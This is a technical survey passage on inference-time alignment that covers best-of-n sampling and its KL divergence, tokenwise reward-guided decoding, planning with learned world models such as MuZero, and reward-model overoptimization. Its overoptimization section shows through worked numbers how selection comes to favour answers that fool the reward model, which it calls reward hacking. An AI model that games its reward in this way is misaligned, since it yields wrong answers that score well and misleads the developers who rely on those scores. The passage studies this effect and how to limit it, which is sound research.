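The reward can only be used to select among answers the policy generates. If a trait appears in one answer in a million, best-of-100 sampling returns it about once in 10,000 prompts, however highly the reward scores it. If a policy has learned to pick option A whatever the question, all the answers in a sample of sixteen may be A, and even a perfect reward model can't be used to select a different option.

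Researchers measure how far best-of-n moves a system away from its original policy with the KL divergence, the same quantity as in the KL penalty. The standard expression is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

where $\pi^{(n)}$ is the policy that best-of-n produces. For $n = 16$ this is about 1.84 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. To derive it, let $u$ be the share of the policy's possible answers, weighted by probability, that score no higher than a given answer. For a single draw, every value of $u$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of $n$ draws, the density is $n u^{n-1}$, and averaging the logarithm of this density gives the expression.

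The derivation assumes that scores vary continuously, so that no answer comes up twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the expression is only an upper bound when a policy has a finite number of possible answers. In the paper's counterexample, two answers are equally likely. Best-of-n can at most make the better one certain, so the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$ (about 0.69), while the expression grows without limit as $n$ increases. The expression is nearly exact when $n^2\delta$ is far below 1, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely answer. For $n = 16$, this means a probability far below 1 in 256. Most paragraph-length answers easily meet this condition, but one-word answers often don't.

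### Steering one token at a time

Reward-guided decoding applies the reward while the policy is still writing. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the usual rule for choosing the token $y_t$ after the text $y_{1:t-1}$:

$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1}) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1}) \, \exp\big(w \, r(x, y_{1:t})\big)$$

This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, applied one token at a time, with the weight $w$ in place of $1/\beta$. Suppose an update has swapped what two commands do, and a policy is about to name one of them. It gives the old command a probability of 0.9 and the new one 0.1. With $w = 5$ and a reward of 0.2 for the text with the old command and 1.0 for the text with the new one, the new command's probability rises to 0.86.

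The rule needs a score for an unfinished answer, but ordinary reward models learn only from finished ones. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model may give partial answers any scores. It could, for example, rank all finished answers perfectly while scoring every unfinished one 0, so it would give no guidance until the last token. The paper's remedy is to train the reward model on beginnings too, treating the beginning of a preferred answer as better than the beginning of a rejected one. This seems to help only partly. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025), which also trains reward models to score partial answers consistently with whole ones, reports consistency of just over 55% after 5 tokens and about 65% after 50.

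Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, instead train a separate network, the prefix scorer, to estimate the average reward a partial answer will get if the original policy completes it. The prefix scorer is a value function, so it combines the objective with predictions about what the policy will write. When developers change the reward, the prefix scorer keeps estimating the old one until they retrain it.

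One exception is that developers who have a prefix scorer for helpfulness and another for brevity can add their scores in any proportion at run time. Mudgal and colleagues combine rewards in this way without further training. This works when each scorer estimates the average reward over possible completions, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead scores a partial answer by its best possible completion. The most helpful completion is usually not the briefest, so adding two such scores can give a total that no single answer achieves.

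An outdated prefix scorer can also weaken the effect of an updated reward. Suppose the new reward favours a trait found in 1% of the policy's answers, but a prefix scorer built for the old reward steers away from the trait and cuts its frequency to 0.1%. If the system writes 100 answers with the old prefix scorer and uses the new reward to pick one, it returns an answer with the trait about 10% of the time, instead of the 63% it would reach without that scorer.

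### Planning with a world model

A planning system chooses actions by predicting their consequences. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind that learns a world model, meaning a network that predicts what would follow from each action. Before every move it runs a tree search, which extends many imagined sequences of actions step by step. A sequence of $k$ actions is worth

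$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^k V(s_k)$$

Here the $r$ terms are the predicted rewards for each step of the search, and $V(s_k)$ is a learned estimate of the reward that comes after the search stops. The search uses a learned proposal policy to choose which actions to try first.

Swapping the reward changes only the $r$ terms in the calculation behind each move, so these systems support the separation argument less well than one might expect from their explicit reward term. Suppose the old goal is five steps to the left in a corridor and the new goal is five steps to the right. A search that looks two steps ahead finds no reward in either direction, so the system follows its old value estimates and goes left. A search that looks five steps ahead can find the new goal, but the proposal policy still gives moves to the left a higher probability, so few of the imagined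 sequences may go right.

The world model also depends on past rewards. MuZero's internal states represent whatever helps to predict rewards, values and the policy's choices, and they don't have to describe the game in full. If the reward used in training never depended on colour, the internal states may omit colour, and the planner then couldn't follow a new reward for collecting yellow objects, however long it searched.

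*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that the learned model becomes less accurate for policies unlike those that collected its training data. A swapped reward calls for such a policy. The study also compared planning with following the proposal policy alone, with the reward unchanged. With enough search, planning did better in two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. In the Atari game Breakout, more search improved the results, but planning never beat the proposal policy. If planning adds so little under the old reward, it is unlikely to override the proposal policy under a new one.

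A planner with an exact simulator that searched every path to its end would need neither value estimates nor a proposal policy, and its choices would fully reflect a new reward. Such a search is possible only in small problems. In larger ones, value estimates and a proposal policy make planning feasible, but they still reflect the old reward after the reward changes.

### Pressure on the reward model's errors

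A system that searches for the highest-scoring answer also favors answers that the reward model mistakenly scores too high. Suppose 10% of a policy's answers are correct and score 1, 89.9% are wrong and score 0, and the remaining 0.1% are wrong but score 2. Best-of-n, which samples n answers and returns the one with the highest score, returns a correct answer 10% of the time when n is 1 and about 90% of the time when n is 100. When n is 1,000, it returns a correct answer only 37% of the time, and a wrong answer that scores 2 the other 63%.

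| Answers drawn | Correct answer returned | Answer that fools the reward model returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 80% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% |

The reward model scores 999 in 1,000 answers correctly, and it helps a great deal when the system draws only a few answers. With 1,000 draws, the system mostly returns answers that the reward model has scored too highly, even though the average score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization.

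Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Human labels were too expensive for the number of tests they wanted, so a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used these to train and check smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the results:

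$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model (this $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty). For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the peak would come at a divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

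Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n for the same gain. Best-of-n stays close to the original policy, with a divergence that grows like $\log n$. Each reinforcement learning update builds on the last, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. The methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning had a lower gold score at first and reached a higher peak. Consulting the reward at run time therefore does not protect against its errors, and in this experiment its best result was slightly worse than that of training on the reward.

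The pattern also appears in later work that measured whether answers were correct. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to choose among answers to school mathematics problems. As they drew more answers, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows the same rise and fall in accuracy on the same set of problems.

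Huang and colleagues also prove that no method of choosing can fully escape the problem. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's typical error (root mean square) on the policy's own answers. Let $C$ measure how rarely the policy gives the answers that an ideal system would give. If the ideal answer has a probability of 1%, $C$ is 100. For any method, there are cases where it falls short of the ideal by at least

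$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With $C = 100$ and an error of 0.04, the shortfall is 0.1 on a scale where the best reward might be 1. The rarer the good answers are, the more accurate the reward model has to be. This makes it harder for developers to redirect a system just by swapping its reward, because a new objective will often favour answers that the old policy rarely gives.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that would make the best $n$ easier to find. The theorem is that, as $n$ grows, the true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once, whatever the true reward is. This seems too strong. Suppose that, in the example above, one answer in a million is correct and scores 3. The share of correct answers then rises at first, falls to about 1% at $n = 10{,}000$, and rises again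 to more than 99% at $n = 10$ million, so it changes direction twice. The theorem does hold when true quality first rises with the score and then falls, which may be common in practice.

Their remedy is to rely less on the score. In soft best-of-n, the system picks an answer with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the score, instead of always taking the top one. A smaller $\lambda$ makes it less likely to pick an answer just because its score is extreme. In experiments with small reward models, a well-chosen $\lambda$ kept the true reward at its peak. However, choosing $\lambda$ requires some measurements of true quality, and in some runs the reward model was so poor that the best choice was to ignore it. Huang and colleagues propose another method, which provably doesn't get worse with more draws. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*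 (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes a variant of best-of-n that provably eliminates reward hacking when performance is measured by how often an answer wins a comparison. These methods limit the damage from the reward model's errors, but they can't supply information it lacks.

Better reward models need more comparisons, and the gains come slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. Their theory says that the gain in true reward can't exceed

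$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is the KL divergence that developers allow, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, raising the limit requires more comparisons rather than further optimization.

In the experiments, the best gold score for each proxy grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. If it were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only about 40%. The data don't clearly favour $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, while with noisy labels $\log M$ fitted slightly better. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse. The theory treats each answer's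 true reward as an independent random draw, whereas real reward models generalize from one answer to similar ones. As in 2022, the gold standard was another reward model, so nobody yet knows whether the law holds for human judgements.

### Training the gains back into the policy

Consulting the reward at run time takes a lot of computation. Best-of-16 writes sixteen answers for every one it returns, and the user has to wait for all of them. In Rashid and colleagues' version of guided decoding, the reward model scores only the policy's most likely next tokens, but with ten candidates per token, a 300-token answer still needs 3,000 scores. Mudgal and colleagues reduce the computation by choosing among short blocks of text. The system writes several continuations, keeps the one that the prefix scorer rates highest, and continues from it. This matched the reward of ordinary best-of-n with up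 to ten times fewer samples.

Developers can avoid generating and scoring several answers for each user request by training the policy to imitate the answers that the reward selected. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on the results of best-of-n, and list several later methods for training a policy to reproduce best-of-n with a single sample. Huang and colleagues describe best-of-n as widely used in the post-training of frontier models. This use in training isn't evidence that deployed chatbots score their answers while they talk to users.

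MuZero does something similar throughout its training, using the results of its planning to train its value estimates and its policy (*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, 2021). *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports tests of versions that search only during training. After training, these versions act on what they learned from the search and no longer plan with the reward.

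Training a policy to imitate the answers that the reward selects removes the separation again. Suppose a policy learns to imitate best-of-16 perfectly, for a reward that favours a trait found in 1% of its original answers. The new policy shows the trait in 15% of its answers with no reward model present. A second round of best-of-16 and imitation raises this to 92%, the same as best-of-256 from the original policy. If developers then decide that the trait was a mistake, they can return to best-of-16 at run time, with a reward that favours answers without the trait. With the original policy, this would practically never return an answer with the trait. With the twice-trained policy, it would do so 28% of the time, because all sixteen answers would have the trait.
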